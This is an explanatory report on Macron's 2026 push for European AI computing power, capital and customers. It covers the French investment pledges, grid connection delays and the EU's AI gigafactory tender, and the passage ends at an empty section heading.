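# Macron's call at the Dublin EU summit for computing power and capital for European AI companies

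## What Macron asked for and the terms needed to follow it

On 13 November 2026 Emmanuel Macron, the president of France, called for more investment in European artificial intelligence (AI) and faster decisions about it in a post on the social media platform X. That day, the leaders of the European Union's 27 member states held their first in-depth discussion of AI, at an informal meeting in Dublin. Macron argued that European AI companies should have computing power, capital and customers within Europe, according to *Roundup* (2026), an account of the meeting by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. Figures followed on 15 November. *IA : Macron veut doter l'Europe d'un gigawatt de capacité de calcul* (Njeh, 2026) reported that Macron wanted one gigawatt of computing capacity before the end of 2028, which meant mobilising about €50 billion over five years, and wanted part of Europe's capacity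 reserved for European users.

Most of the terms in that list are easy to misread. A gigawatt is a unit of electrical power, but here it describes computing capacity. The €50 billion is an amount "to mobilise", which does not mean that anyone has agreed to pay it.

### Compute, training and inference

Compute is the processing capacity, mostly specialised chips in data centres, that companies use to train and run AI models. An AI chip is a processor built for the calculations those models need, most often a graphics processing unit, or GPU. (The name is a leftover from computer graphics, which needs the same sort of arithmetic: a vast number of simple sums at once.)

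People usually measure a data centre's computing capacity by its electrical power, because power limits how many chips the site can run. If one chip, with its share of the cooling and networking, draws two kilowatts, one gigawatt runs about 500,000 chips. For a single user, a more helpful unit is the GPU-hour, which is one AI chip running for one hour. A start-up with 100,000 GPU-hours could run 100 chips for about six weeks. The unit is rough because a new chip does far more work in an hour than one from a few years ago, so two programmes that offer the same number of GPU-hours may provide quite different amounts of compute.

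A company uses the chips in two phases, training and inference, according to a policy paper on AI by the Groupe d'études géopolitiques (2025), a Paris think tank. Training builds a model from data. Inference is running the finished model for users, to answer a question or carry out a task.

Training a leading model takes a great many chips in one place. During training, software feeds the model a batch of text, images or code, measures how wrong the model's predictions are, adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly, and repeats the process with the next batch. A training run that needs 7.2 million GPU-hours would take one chip about 820 years, while 10,000 chips could finish it in 30 days. Each chip handles a slice of the job, and at every step the chips have to combine their results before they can continue. A slow connection leaves thousands of expensive chips idle, so companies pack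 them close together and connect them with very fast networks. Companies can spread a run across several sites, but they then need very fast links between the sites and a good deal of extra engineering.

Compute spread around a continent can support many research projects and smaller models, but it can't easily be used to train a leading model. This is true even if the total is large. For example, ten countries with 1,000 chips each have as many GPU-hours between them as one country with 10,000, but the single country could train a leading model more easily.

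Groupe d'études géopolitiques estimated that the cost of training a model to a given level of performance falls by a factor of nearly four each year, thanks to better hardware and algorithms. On that trend, matching a model that cost €100 million to train would cost about €25 million a year later and a little over €6 million the year after. This helps companies that are content to match an older model more than those that want to compete with the leaders, because the leaders spend their savings on bigger training runs.

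Inference places a different demand on chips. A single answer needs only one chip or a small group of them, and each user's answer is independent of the others, so a company can spread the work over many data centres. But the work is continuous and grows with use. If one chip could serve 20 people at once (an invented figure), 2,000 simultaneous users would need 100 chips and two million would need 100,000. A user who leaves an AI agent working all afternoon takes up far more capacity than one who asks for a recipe. An AI company's success can therefore leave it short of compute, even if it never trains another model.

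Few young companies have the money or time to build a data centre, which takes land, a large grid connection, a supply of chips and several years. Companies without their own data centres have to rent computing power, usually from big cloud companies, and American ones hold most of the world's computing power for AI. Renting lets a company start quickly and avoid being stuck with old chips when better ones appear. But the provider could raise its prices or serve other customers first when chips are scarce, and it sometimes sells AI models of its own. Governments also worry about technological sovereignty, the ability to obtain and run key technologies without depending on foreign suppliers who could withdraw them.

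Reserving part of Europe's computing capacity for European companies, as Macron proposed, would deal with the queue for access, but it wouldn't by itself settle the price or who makes the chips.

### What a billion euros can mean

Politicians and journalists tend to add up different kinds of money as if they were the same. The simplest kind is a public grant, which the recipient doesn't pay back. A government expects a public loan to be repaid with interest, though it may charge less or wait longer than a bank would. A public guarantee is a promise to a lender that the government will cover some of the loss if the borrower fails. The government may pay nothing when it signs a guarantee, and it may never have to pay, or may end up paying the full amount.

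Private investors mostly either buy shares or lend. An investor who buys new shares gives the company money in return for part ownership. The company never has to repay that money, but the founders give up some of the profits and usually some of the control. A lender takes no ownership, but the company owes the money even if the business does badly.

Governments borrow too, and so can the EU as a whole. France again proposed joint EU borrowing for strategic investments before a leaders' retreat in February 2026, but Germany did not support it, according to *Outcome of the 12 February 2026 EU leaders' competitiveness retreat*, a briefing for the European Parliament (Papunen and Worum, 2026).

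The choice between shares and debt depends a lot on what the money is for. A bank that lends for a data centre can estimate how much it would recover from the building, the chips and the tenants' contracts if the borrower couldn't repay. A company that develops AI models mostly has its staff and a model that a rival may overtake in months. These are poor security for a loan, so it usually sells shares instead. The large funding rounds it needs to expand once it has a product are called growth capital. The public-private "scale-up" fund that Macron mentioned on 15 November is for the largest of these investments.

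Macron's request for customers is also partly a request for compute and capital, because an AI company with a long contract from a ministry or a car maker can show it to a lender, and so can the data centre that rents chips to that company. One way governments can supply customers is European preference, meaning rules that favour European suppliers in public purchasing or subsidies.

Mobilised investment means public money plus the private money that a government expects to follow it, so the total exceeds what governments pay.

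Suppose, as an invented example, that a data centre costs €400 million. A government grants €100 million, private investors buy €100 million of shares in the company that will own the site, and banks lend the other €200 million. The project has three private euros for every public one, and the minister announces €400 million of mobilised investment, four times the grant.

The €400 million figure is honest as long as the reader knows what it includes. But if the minister announces it before the banks have signed, and they then lend only half as much, the data centre has to shrink or wait while press articles still cite €400 million. If the investors would have built the data centre anyway, the grant mobilised no extra investment and only made their project cheaper. And if an EU programme and a national government each announce the same site, a careless reader will count €800 million.

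If the government offers a guarantee instead of a grant, the gap between the headline total and the spending in the public accounts is even larger. Investors again put in €100 million, but the banks now lend €300 million because the government has promised to cover their first €100 million of losses. The total is still €400 million, though the government has paid nothing so far. If the data centre fails and the banks lose €60 million, the government owes them €60 million.

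Large figures in this debate are easier to judge if you know how much of the money is public, who has signed, and whether any of it has been counted before. Macron's €50 billion is a mobilised total, not an amount that governments have agreed to pay. The same is true of the roughly €30 billion that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, cited in Dublin for seven AI gigafactories, the EU's name for very large, partly publicly funded data centres for advanced AI models.

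### Who decides in the EU

Macron also asked for faster decisions. The EU's structure is part of the obstacle, because different institutions set the direction, write the proposals and vote on them.

The leaders of the member states meet as the European Council, usually four times a year. They set the EU's general direction and priorities, traditionally by adopting written conclusions, and mostly decide by consensus. By its own description, the European Council does not negotiate or adopt EU laws. The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts proposed laws. The European Parliament, whose members voters elect directly, and the Council of the EU, where ministers from the national governments sit, must then agree on them. The Council of the EU is a separate institution from the European Council. For most laws, its ministers need only a qualified majority, which is normally 55% of the member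 states with 65% of the EU's population.

The EU's long-term budget is harder to adopt. It is a seven-year plan that caps each broad category of spending in each year. Article 312 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (EUR-Lex, 2016) requires the national ministers in the Council to adopt it unanimously, after a majority of all members of the European Parliament have consented. The EU's leaders could unanimously decide to let the ministers adopt it by qualified majority instead. The three institutions also agree an annual budget, which must stay within the long-term plan.

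Unanimity gives every government a veto, and a government can use its veto over one issue to bargain about another. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2021) recounted that in November 2020 Poland and Hungary blocked the decision on how the EU raises its revenue, although they had no particular objection to it. They objected to a separate rule tying EU money to the rule of law. They could not stop that rule on their own, because it needed only a qualified majority, so they held up a part of the package that needed unanimity. The Council adopted the long-term budget on 17 December, about a month later.

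If the governments miss the deadline, EU spending continues because the treaty extends the ceilings from the final year of the current plan until a new one is ready. That protects existing programmes better than new ones, and the money for AI that leaders discussed in Dublin depends heavily on a new one, the proposed European Competitiveness Fund, which would finance strategic industries within the budget for 2028 to 2034. A government that is happy with the old ceilings has less reason to hurry than Macron does.

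The Dublin meeting could not settle any of this, because informal leaders' meetings adopt no binding conclusions. The country holding the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU, then Ireland, customarily hosts them. The Irish presidency's *Informal meeting of EU Heads of State or Government* described the purpose in advance as open political discussion and strategic reflection.

Such meetings can still be useful. At the February 2026 retreat, which was also informal, France wanted European preference, which several northern countries called harmful. Papunen and Worum reported that the leaders reached a rough consensus on a targeted version for selected strategic sectors. The Commission then knew roughly what governments would accept, but it still had to draft proposals, and ministers and the Parliament still had to vote on them.

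Under a procedure called enhanced cooperation, at least nine member states can go ahead with a measure without the governments that are reluctant to join. In February, Macron threatened to explore that route if there was too little progress by June. The procedure has a drawback for anyone seeking money, because the countries that take part normally have to pay for the measure themselves.

On his own, a French president can call a summit and seek private investors for projects in France. He can also spend French funds on AI if the French parliament approves the money. All 26 other governments must agree to change the EU's long-term budget, but a qualified majority is enough to change an EU law. The European Parliament must also agree in both cases.

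Macron has made full use of the powers in the first group. He persuaded SoftBank, the Japanese investment company, to invest up to €75 billion in French projects, according to Energy Connects' *Macron’s G7 Legacy Hangs on Fickle AI Funding and Data Centers* (2026), and he chaired a technology summit in Paris on 2 December 2026 with the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten. The rest will take longer than his remaining term. In June 2026 he had less than a year left in office, and the next long-term budget starts in 2028, which is also his own deadline for the gigawatt.

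## Macron's AI promises from February 2025 to May 2026, and what came of them

Macron had been making a similar case for almost two years before Dublin, at first offering very little public money. On 10 February 2025 he closed the first day of the AI Action Summit in Paris, which he co-chaired with Indian prime minister Narendra Modi, by celebrating €109 billion of investment in French AI. In *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle*, Macron (2025) described the money as private, partly French and partly foreign, and said it would come over several years. It was for data centres and partnerships with French companies.

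Much of what he wanted in Dublin was already in that speech. He wanted more computing capacity and urged European companies to buy European, citing an agreement that Peugeot and Citroën had just reached with Mistral, the French developer of AI models. He complained that "we are most of the time too slow" and promised to handle data centre projects the way France had handled the restoration of Notre-Dame cathedral, with a clear timetable, simpler procedures and somebody in charge. His position on capital changed most afterwards. In February 2025 the capital came from private investors, and he left Europe's own plans to von der Leyen, who the next day launched InvestAI, a programme to mobilise €200 billion for AI.

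Macron said the €109 billion was "at the right scale" beside recent American announcements, relative to the size of the two economies. OpenAI and its partners had just announced $500 billion for Stargate, a data centre project. The French sum was a little over a fifth of that, and the French economy is about a tenth the size of the American one, so France had promised more for its size. But Stargate was only one project. The big American cloud companies had spent more than $100 billion on AI infrastructure in 2024 alone, according to *Financer les infrastructures pour une IA européenne compétitive* (Doan, Levy and Storchan, 2025), a paper that the Groupe d'études géopolitiques published on the day of Macron's speech.

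### Who promised the €109 billion

Reuters journalist Stargardter listed the main pledges as the Élysée and the companies stated them. Managers, a Tunisian business magazine, added details of the Emirati and Canadian plans. *France secures €109bn AI investment to counter Stargate and US tech dominance*, in the trade publication Capacity, named the largest French contribution.

| Investor | Home | Pledge | Purpose and place |
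|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates, through the fund MGX | UAE | up to €50 billion | an AI campus of one gigawatt |
| Brookfield | Canada | €20 billion by 2030 | €15 billion of it for data centres |
| Fluidstack | Britain | €10 billion in a first phase | an AI supercomputer, due to run by 2026 |
| Amazon | United States | €6 billion by 2031 | cloud infrastructure |
| Digital Realty | United States | up to €6 billion | data centres around Paris and in Marseille |
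| Apollo | United States | $5 billion at first | energy projects linked to AI |
| Iliad | France | €3 billion | AI infrastructure |
| Equinix | United States | €630 million | part of a plan for ten data centres around Paris and one in Bordeaux |
| Mistral | France | no amount given | a supercomputer |

These pledges total roughly €100 billion. The Emirates and Brookfield account for €70 billion, nearly two thirds of the headline figure. In all, investors from outside Europe account for about €87 billion, or 80% of it. Iliad's €3 billion is the only sum on the list from a company based in the EU.

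Some of the pledges were much firmer than others. The €109 billion total is hard to reach without counting the Emirates' money at or near its upper limit. Fluidstack had signed a memorandum of understanding with the French government, which normally records an intention to invest rather than an obligation. Amazon had already pledged more than €1.2 billion of its €6 billion nine months earlier at Choose France, Macron's annual summit for foreign investors. Apollo's money was for energy, which AI needs, rather than for chips.

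The origin of the money matters because Macron later called for computing power and capital for European AI companies. A foreign-owned data centre in France adds computing capacity there, and a French start-up may be able to rent some of it, but the owner still decides who gets the chips and at what price. French companies were behind only 9% of the capacity that data centre projects had reserved in France, according to *Centres de donnée Data centers* (2026), an account by the regional news site Breizh-Info of work by the Shift Project, a French think tank on energy and climate.

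François Ruffin, a left-wing candidate for the 2027 presidential election, has attacked the policy on these grounds. His campaign's *Plan DATA CENTERS* (Nous Président !, 2026) complains that the state offers data centres faster grid connections and lower electricity tax without asking for anything in return, while most of the value goes back to the United States, where companies design and sell the services that run on the machines. The plan accepts that France needs its own computing capacity for researchers, public administration and businesses, so the dispute with Macron is mainly over who should own the data centres and on what terms.

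### From pledges to sites

Almost a year after the summit, Anne Le Hénanff, the minister for AI, invited the developers to a meeting in Paris to take stock of progress. According to *Rencontres des Centres de données* (2026), a press release of 30 January from the ministère chargé de l’Intelligence artificielle et du Numérique, officials had by then identified 63 suitable sites, compared with the 35 Macron had mentioned in his speech. Developers had secured 26 of the 63. Of the 13 developers that had made announcements at the summit or at Choose France events, more than three quarters had a site or were securing one. Developers were seeking 28.6 gigawatts of electrical power in total, and 5.8 gigawatts of that, about a fifth, had both a site and a commitment to connect it to the grid.

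That is progress, because a developer will struggle to borrow for a data centre without land and a power supply, but these steps come before construction. The ministry gave no figure for money spent or chips installed, so we can't tell from its numbers how much of the €109 billion had turned into computing capacity.

Data centre projects kept reserving more power during 2026. Breizh-Info put the total at 5 gigawatts at the end of 2024, 14 in November 2025 and almost 21 in October 2026. This count is evidently broader than the ministry's. A developer can reserve a place on the electricity grid before starting construction.

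Commentators sometimes blur the difference between investment announced and investment received. *Souveraineté numérique* (2026), a report from the French business school EGE, cited a United Nations figure of $69 billion of investment announced for data centres in France within nine months. Ruffin's campaign, though critical of the policy, wrote that France had attracted $69 billion in 2025, as if the money had already arrived.

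An MP at a hearing of the Assemblée nationale put French public spending on AI since 2018 at €2.5 billion. The headline figure for private investment was more than forty times as large. In a written question to the minister, *Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle*, another MP, Valentin, mentioned a further €655 million that the government announced in June 2026.

### Nuclear electricity and the wait for a connection

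Macron presented electricity as France's main attraction for these investors. In the February 2025 speech he said that nuclear plants produced more than 75% of it, that it was low-carbon, and that France had exported 90 terawatt-hours the year before. He adapted Donald Trump's slogan "drill, baby, drill" to "plug, baby, plug", saying that France had no need to drill.

The arithmetic mostly supports him. A data centre that draws one gigawatt all year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours, so the exported electricity could have run about ten gigawatts of data centres continuously. The one gigawatt Macron wanted in November 2026 would use less than a tenth of the exports, and the 5.8 gigawatts with sites and grid commitments would use a little over half. At full power, all 21 gigawatts of reservations would need about 184 terawatt-hours, twice the exports, but some of those projects will never be built and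 data centres rarely draw all the power they reserve.

The Shift Project's *Déploiement actuel et à venir des centres de données en France* (2026) agreed that France has an electricity surplus, and that more than 95% of its electricity came from nuclear and renewable sources in 2025. But it objected that an annual surplus doesn't guarantee enough electricity at every moment, or room on the grid in every area. A country can export plenty in June and still be short on a cold evening in January. France also already benefits from exporting its surplus, which earns money and cuts emissions when it replaces fossil power in neighbouring countries.

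The surplus could also disappear by 2035 if French drivers, factories and households switch from fossil fuels to electricity as planned. In the Shift Project's high scenario, data centres would by then use 80 terawatt-hours a year, twice as much as all electrified transport. The researchers thought the risk of conflict with other electricity users was limited until 2035, unless renewable energy grows more slowly than planned. The risk is greater by 2050, when current trends would leave France short of power without a very large and successful expansion of nuclear or renewable energy.

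The grid connection is the bigger problem for a 2028 deadline. A large data centre needs its own link to the high-voltage grid, and the grid operator, RTE, may have to build new lines and substations before it can supply the site. Developers wait up to nine years in the most crowded parts of the Paris region, according to Loupia (2026) of the French technology site Clubic. That is longer than it takes to get the permits and build the site. The region's planning agency, the Institut Paris Region, also blamed the delays on phantom projects, which can take up places in the queue.

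The region's demand is still rising. *Les data centers pourraient mobiliser l’équivalent de huit réacteurs nucléaires en Île-de-France* (Raby, 2026) reported the agency's estimate that data centres there could reach 6.5 to 8 gigawatts by 2040.

The government responded by picking sites where the wait is shorter. In January 2026 the ministry named five "fast track" sites that could get connections of more than 700 megawatts within three to four years: Escaudain, Le Bosquel and the port of Dunkirk in the north, and Fouju and Montereau in the Paris region. Three of them had a developer. That wait is much shorter than nine years, but if it began in January 2026, the power would arrive between early 2029 and early 2030, just too late for Macron's target of a gigawatt by the end of 2028. Fluidstack's original date of 2026 also looks very optimistic for a site of that size.

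So France did have the electricity in 2025, and "plug, baby, plug" was fair as a statement about energy. The sockets take years.

### Whether €109 billion was enough

Doan and colleagues thought Macron's figure was far too small. They estimated that France needed €250 to 300 billion, more than twice as much.

The estimate started from a forecast that American AI data centres would grow from 3.3 gigawatts in 2023 to 56 gigawatts in 2028. The French economy is about a tenth as large as the American one, so France should have about a tenth of the capacity, or 5 to 6 gigawatts. By this estimate, that would support three to five world-class AI developers, depending on how the companies split the chips between training and inference.

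They then multiplied the capacity by the price of equipping it with the coming generation of chips from Nvidia, the American chip designer. That price would be €40 to 50 billion per gigawatt. Their range of €250 to 300 billion for five to six gigawatts uses only the top price. At €40 billion per gigawatt, the same capacity would cost €200 to 240 billion.

The choice of chip matters even more. The paper put the cost of a gigawatt of Nvidia's previous-generation chips at €15 to 23 billion, so 5 to 6 gigawatts would cost between €75 billion and €138 billion. Macron's €109 billion falls inside that range. The older chips would be poor value, though, because they do less work with the same electricity, and France would have matched the American share in gigawatts but not in computing.

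I think the American forecast is the weaker part of the calculation, because a second forecast in the same paper puts AI data centres worldwide at about 40 gigawatts in 2030.

That is less than the first forecast's figure for the United States alone two years earlier. If the American figure is too high, France's need shrinks in proportion. That need also rests on a political choice to match the United States relative to the size of France's economy. A government that only wanted enough capacity for its own researchers and public services would need much less.

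Macron later asked for one gigawatt for all of Europe, at about €50 billion. That nearly matches their highest estimate of the price per gigawatt, but the capacity is at most a fifth of what they wanted for France alone by the same year.

Two other figures are attributed to Macron: that Europe holds 3 to 5% of the world's computing power, and that it should aim for 20% of data centres. Neither is in his closing speech at the Paris summit. The first is close to Doan and colleagues' estimate that Europe has 4 to 5% of the world's AI computing power, or about 0.25 gigawatts.

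The 20% aim is modest if it covers all data centres in Europe, whoever owns them. According to the same paper, Europe already hosted 18% of the world's data centre capacity, although European companies owned very little of it. If the aim covers only AI computing power, Europe would need 8 of the 40 gigawatts forecast for 2030, about 32 times what it had.

### From private investors to European money

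On 11 February 2026, a year after the Paris summit, Macron told industry leaders in Antwerp that the EU budget for 2028 to 2034 had to give Europe much more money to spend. He also called for "Eurobonds for the future", joint EU borrowing to invest in AI, quantum computing, defence, space and clean technology (Macron, 2026, *Discours du Président de la République lors du troisième Sommet industriel européen*).

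Macron argued for borrowing because, he said, no government wanted to pay more into the EU budget and there was no room for new European taxes. He also argued that investors around the world wanted a safe alternative to the dollar and would happily buy more common European debt. He pointed to July 2020, when EU leaders agreed to borrow €750 billion together because the pandemic had hit every country at once. In the financial crisis a decade earlier, governments had believed that only the most indebted countries were in trouble, and they had taken years to act.

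The comparison to the pandemic explains why Macron kept talking about an emergency and why he had trouble persuading others. Everyone could see the pandemic, but a shortage of AI chips or a flood of Chinese exports hurts some countries sooner than others. Germany, as the previous section described, did not support the idea.

Macron also wanted more private capital, this time from Europeans. He said they held nearly €30 trillion in savings, too much of it in bonds, and that about €300 billion a year left to finance the American economy. To redirect some of this money, he backed a single European capital market and securitisation, in which a bank bundles its loans and sells them to investors so that it can lend more. The single capital market was one of the reforms he threatened to pursue through enhanced cooperation.

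Macron had also hardened his request for customers. In 2025 he had called buying European "a good reflex", but now he wanted rules requiring a minimum percentage of European content in strategic sectors. Such rules are in tension with the €109 billion, which he described in the same speech as "commitments" and cited as proof that American companies could be persuaded to build data centres in Europe instead of just selling to it. He reconciled the two by suggesting that foreign companies that invest in Europe could benefit from European preference. That makes preference more attractive to investors, and probably to the northern governments that dislike it, but it does little for technological sovereignty if a qualifying company can still withdraw its technology.

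On 22 May 2026 he repeated the argument at a forum at the supercomputing centre of the CEA, the French atomic energy commission, south of Paris. Science|Business reported that he called for a larger EU budget and a coalition of European research institutes, and that he named possible partners in Germany, the Netherlands and Belgium. The CEA (2026) added that he wanted heavier European investment and a stronger preference for European technologies in strategic sectors. The forum was about computing, so he was already making all three of his Dublin requests, and he wanted the EU budget to supply part of the capital.

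He also blamed European rules for the shortage of capital. He said the Americans had an integrated market and companies that invested on a continental scale, while Europe's regulations for banks and insurers were "preventing them from financing innovation". According to TVC News, he also wanted changes to competition policy so that large European technology companies could emerge. Fifteen months earlier, Doan and colleagues had recommended joint borrowing and looser rules for banks and insurers.

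The money Macron could announce that day was French. *France Adds €1.55 Billion for Quantum and Semiconductor Development* (The Quantum Insider, 2026) lists €1 billion for quantum technologies and €550 million for semiconductors, including chips for AI and data centres. Both sums came from France 2030, a national investment programme, although the €550 million was for a European semiconductor initiative that France runs with several other member states.

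Macron also continued to seek foreign investment. At Choose France in June 2026, Macron (2026) announced €93 billion of it, including €45 billion for SoftBank's AI plans. He excluded the rest of SoftBank's possible €75 billion because it might only come in later years.

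## Computing capacity: the plan for seven AI gigafactories, 2025 to 2026

The European plan that Macron left to von der Leyen in February 2025, her €200 billion InvestAI programme, was supposed to include €20 billion for AI gigafactories. By early December 2026 the plan was still at the bidding stage, and the EU had not chosen anyone to build a gigafactory.

The plan was originally for three to five sites with 100,000 AI chips each, according to BeBeez's *European Commission receives 76 expressions of interest for AI gigafactories initiative* (2025). The Commission asked for expressions of interest, and 76 groups had replied by the deadline of 20 June 2025. Von der Leyen called the response "overwhelming", though an expression of interest isn't a bid and required little of the groups. The formal call for bids opened on 30 July 2026 and covers up to seven sites, four medium and three large.

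### How €20 billion became €30 billion

The 2025 plan totalled €20 billion for up to five sites, according to Digital Watch's *EU partners with EIB to support AI gigafactories*. The total von der Leyen quoted in Dublin was roughly €30 billion for seven. Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories* broke this down into up to €10 billion of EU and national money and at least €20 billion from private investors. The €20 billion was therefore the total in the first version of the plan and the private part in the second, and adding the two totals would count the same plan twice. The amount per site has risen only slightly, from €4 billion with five sites to €4.3 billion with seven.

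The €30 billion seems to follow from a funding cap in the *Tender Specifications* (2026) of the European High-Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), the EU body that runs Europe's shared supercomputers. The EU will pay at most 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment, and member states must pay at least as much. The EU's maximum for all seven sites is €5 billion, which is 17% of about €29 billion, so the builders would have to buy about that much equipment to receive the full €10 billion of public money. They would also have to pay for buildings, electricity and staff.

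Very little of the public money is certain. The EU has firmly committed about €1 billion (Open Future, *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories*, 2026), and member states have to match it, for a total of €2 billion, or 7% of the headline figure. The EU's other €4 billion depends on the 2028 to 2034 budget, which governments are still negotiating.

### Who pays, who owns the machines and who can use them

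The EU promised to buy computing time once a site is open instead of paying part of the construction costs directly, as Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explained. Similarly, a town council might get a swimming pool built by booking five years of school lessons there instead of paying the builder.

| | Medium site | Large site |
|---|---|---|
| Number planned | 4 | 3 |
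| Minimum chips at opening, in H100-equivalents | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum chips at full size, in H100-equivalents | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| Minimum power at full size | 120 megawatts | 150 megawatts |
| Firm EU money per site | €100 million | €200 million |
| Further EU money per site, if the next budget allows it | up to €400 million | up to €800 million |
| Possible host countries | Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, France, Poland | Germany, Greece, Italy, Portugal, Spain |

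The bidders are consortia of companies, investors and sometimes public bodies. American firms can join, but a company under European control has to lead the consortium, and the site has to be in the EU. EuroHPC JU's *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026), a preliminary briefing for bidders, also listed as requirements an average turnover above €200 million a year and recent experience of building and running an AI data centre of at least 5 megawatts. The 5-megawatt minimum is low for a project whose site has to reach 120 or 150 megawatts.

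Half of a bid's final score depends on its quality, which covers the technical design, the finances and the benefits to Europe. A quarter depends on the number of chips and the services that come with them, and a quarter on price. EuroHPC JU compares prices per unit of performance, so a fast chip at €7 an hour can beat a slow one at €3. The cheapest bid gets 100 points for price and the others get proportionally fewer. One that costs 25% more gets 80, which lowers its final score by five points.

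A bid needs firm money from its host government, so if a government will pay for only one site, the second-best bid in that country loses however well it scored. As soon as the call opened, France committed €100 million to buy computing time for public administrations, including research and hospitals. This is the same amount as the EU's firm contribution to a medium site. Eighteen member states had joined the purchase by then, but the Netherlands, whose prime minister chaired the Paris summit with Macron in December, had not.

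The winning consortium then has up to 18 months to raise the money, buy the chips and open the site. The machines are the consortium's to acquire and run, not the EU's. The EU and the member states pay nothing until the site has passed a technical audit and opened, and then they pay in instalments over five years, at a price agreed in advance. If a consortium goes bankrupt during construction, taxpayers don't lose these payments. But it also means that private investors and lenders have to put up nearly the whole €30 billion first, and only recover the public €10 billion later, as sales. (A bank may lend more readily against a signed contract with governments, which is the point of the arrangement.)

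For the first phase of a large site, €200 million from the EU and €200 million from member states would buy 200 million hours of computing time over five years, if an hour of one H100's computing power cost €2. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that serves as the unit of account. The site's 40,000 H100-equivalents would offer about 1.75 billion hours in that time, so the public would get about 11%, and the consortium would have to sell the rest. The €2 price is invented, and at €1 the public share would double.

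Governments intend their share of the capacity for users such as researchers, public administrations and small companies. Part of it will be platforms for people who build their own models, and part will be ready-made AI services for those who don't. Anyone else can buy time from the consortium on commercial terms, including customers outside Europe, if they pass a security screening. Macron's wish to reserve some of Europe's capacity for European users goes further than the call, which guarantees only the public share.

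Even the public share may be hard to use for training a leading model, because the consortium only has to free up a large block of chips "on a best-efforts basis". A public research laboratory could be entitled to plenty of GPU-hours and still have to negotiate for the use of 10,000 chips at once for a month.

The public buyers also risk overpaying. The cost of renting a given chip usually falls as better ones appear, but the buyers would keep paying the agreed amounts until 2033 for a site that opens in 2028. EuroHPC JU has reduced this risk for the later expansion contracts by tying 80% of the price to inflation and to what cloud companies charge.

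### What €30 billion would buy

Four of the seven sites need at least 75,000 chips each and the other three need at least 100,000 each, for a minimum of 600,000. At that minimum, €30 billion comes to €50,000 per chip.

The 600,000 total may represent far fewer physical chips, because EuroHPC JU counts in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, which launched in 2022. It counts Nvidia's newer GB300 as 4.55 H100s and its Vera Rubin as 7.26. The 2025 plan was for 100,000 chips per site, but a large site could reach that count with fewer than 14,000 Vera Rubin chips, and all seven sites could reach their minimums with about 83,000.

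Macron's estimate of €50 billion per gigawatt gives a rough idea of current costs. If each chip draws two kilowatts, that is €100,000 per chip, including its share of the building, or about €14,000 per H100-equivalent for Vera Rubin chips and €22,000 for GB300s. The newest chips may well draw more power. At three kilowatts, a Vera Rubin would cost €150,000, or about €21,000 per H100-equivalent.

So €50,000 per H100-equivalent is more than twice what it should cost to build with new chips. Either the consortia will build far more than the minimum, or they won't spend €30 billion. They have only limited reason to build more, because a large site earns no extra points in the scoring beyond 200,000 H100-equivalents. At the costs above, a site of that size would cost about €3 to 4 billion. The EU's 17% would then be at most €500 to 700 million, well short of the €1 billion it has provisionally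 budgeted.

However, €30 billion looks too small to fill the sites' minimum power capacity with chips. The minimums for the seven sites add up to 930 megawatts, which would cost about €46 billion to fill at Macron's price. The chip and power minimums roughly match only for old hardware. Supplying 150 megawatts for 100,000 chips gives each chip 1.5 kilowatts, roughly what an H100 needs, while 14,000 new chips could run on about 40 megawatts. EuroHPC JU lets bidders argue for a smaller power supply, so the size of the sites will stay uncertain until the winning bids are public.

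Even the full 930 megawatts is modest by American standards. Colossus 2, the largest operating AI data centre in September 2026, had an estimated 946 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. Microsoft said in January 2025 that it would spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in a single financial year. The whole gigafactory plan would spend about $34 billion over several years, according to the dollar conversion in Shelton (2026), *EU aims to build AI gigafactories of its own*.

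The best estimate of Europe's share of the world's AI computing power is still Doan and colleagues' 4 to 5%, or about 0.25 gigawatts. This figure makes most sense as a share by location. A share by ownership would be lower, since European companies own so little of the data centre capacity in Europe. Pilz and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, also counted by location and found that about 75% of the computing power they could identify was in the United States and 15% in China. The remaining 10% for all other countries is consistent with 4 to 5% for Europe.

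The gigafactories alone wouldn't raise that share. Europe's 0.25 gigawatts plus all seven sites at full power would be about 3% of the 40 gigawatts forecast worldwide for 2030, a smaller share than Europe has now. Private projects, such as those in France, would have to supply the growth.

### Why the plan is late

EuroHPC JU had no legal mandate to carry out the gigafactory plan until a new regulation took effect on 20 January 2026. It had said in answers to bidders' questions that it planned the call for "February 2026 or later", and the call came at the end of July.

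The original deadline for bids was 12 November, the day before the leaders met in Dublin. By 5 November, the deadline for large sites had already moved to 3 December. That day, EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) extended only the deadline for medium sites, to 4 February 2027, because some member states still had to complete their budget procedures before they could commit money. France is in the medium group, so bids to build there are due by the February deadline.

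This stems from the larger dispute over the EU's next long-term budget. On the morning of the Dublin meeting, *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc's first AI summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) described the gigafactories as held up by the dispute over competitiveness spending from 2028. A consortium has to plan a full-size site now, though the EU has promised only a fifth of its share. If the rest never comes, the site could end up smaller than planned (a third of the size, for a medium one), with a power connection that is too big for it.

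The deadline for large-site bids passed on 3 December. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) gave early 2027 as the date for choosing winners. That will leave little time to assess the medium-site bids, which are now due in February. The Commission wants the infrastructure running by mid-2028, according to Euronews' *L'UE lance un appel à projet pour sept gigafactories d'IA nouvelle génération* (2026). A consortium that signs in March 2027 and uses all 18 months allowed would open in September 2028, after that target.

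That would be only the first phase. The EU can't award money for the expansion before 2028, and consortia then have up to a year to carry it out, so full-size sites are unlikely before 2029. In the first phase, EuroHPC JU expects a medium site to need 15 to 30 megawatts and a large one 20 to 50. The seven sites together would have 120 to 270 megawatts, about an eighth to a quarter of the gigawatt that Macron wants by the end of 2028.

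### Whether enough customers will come

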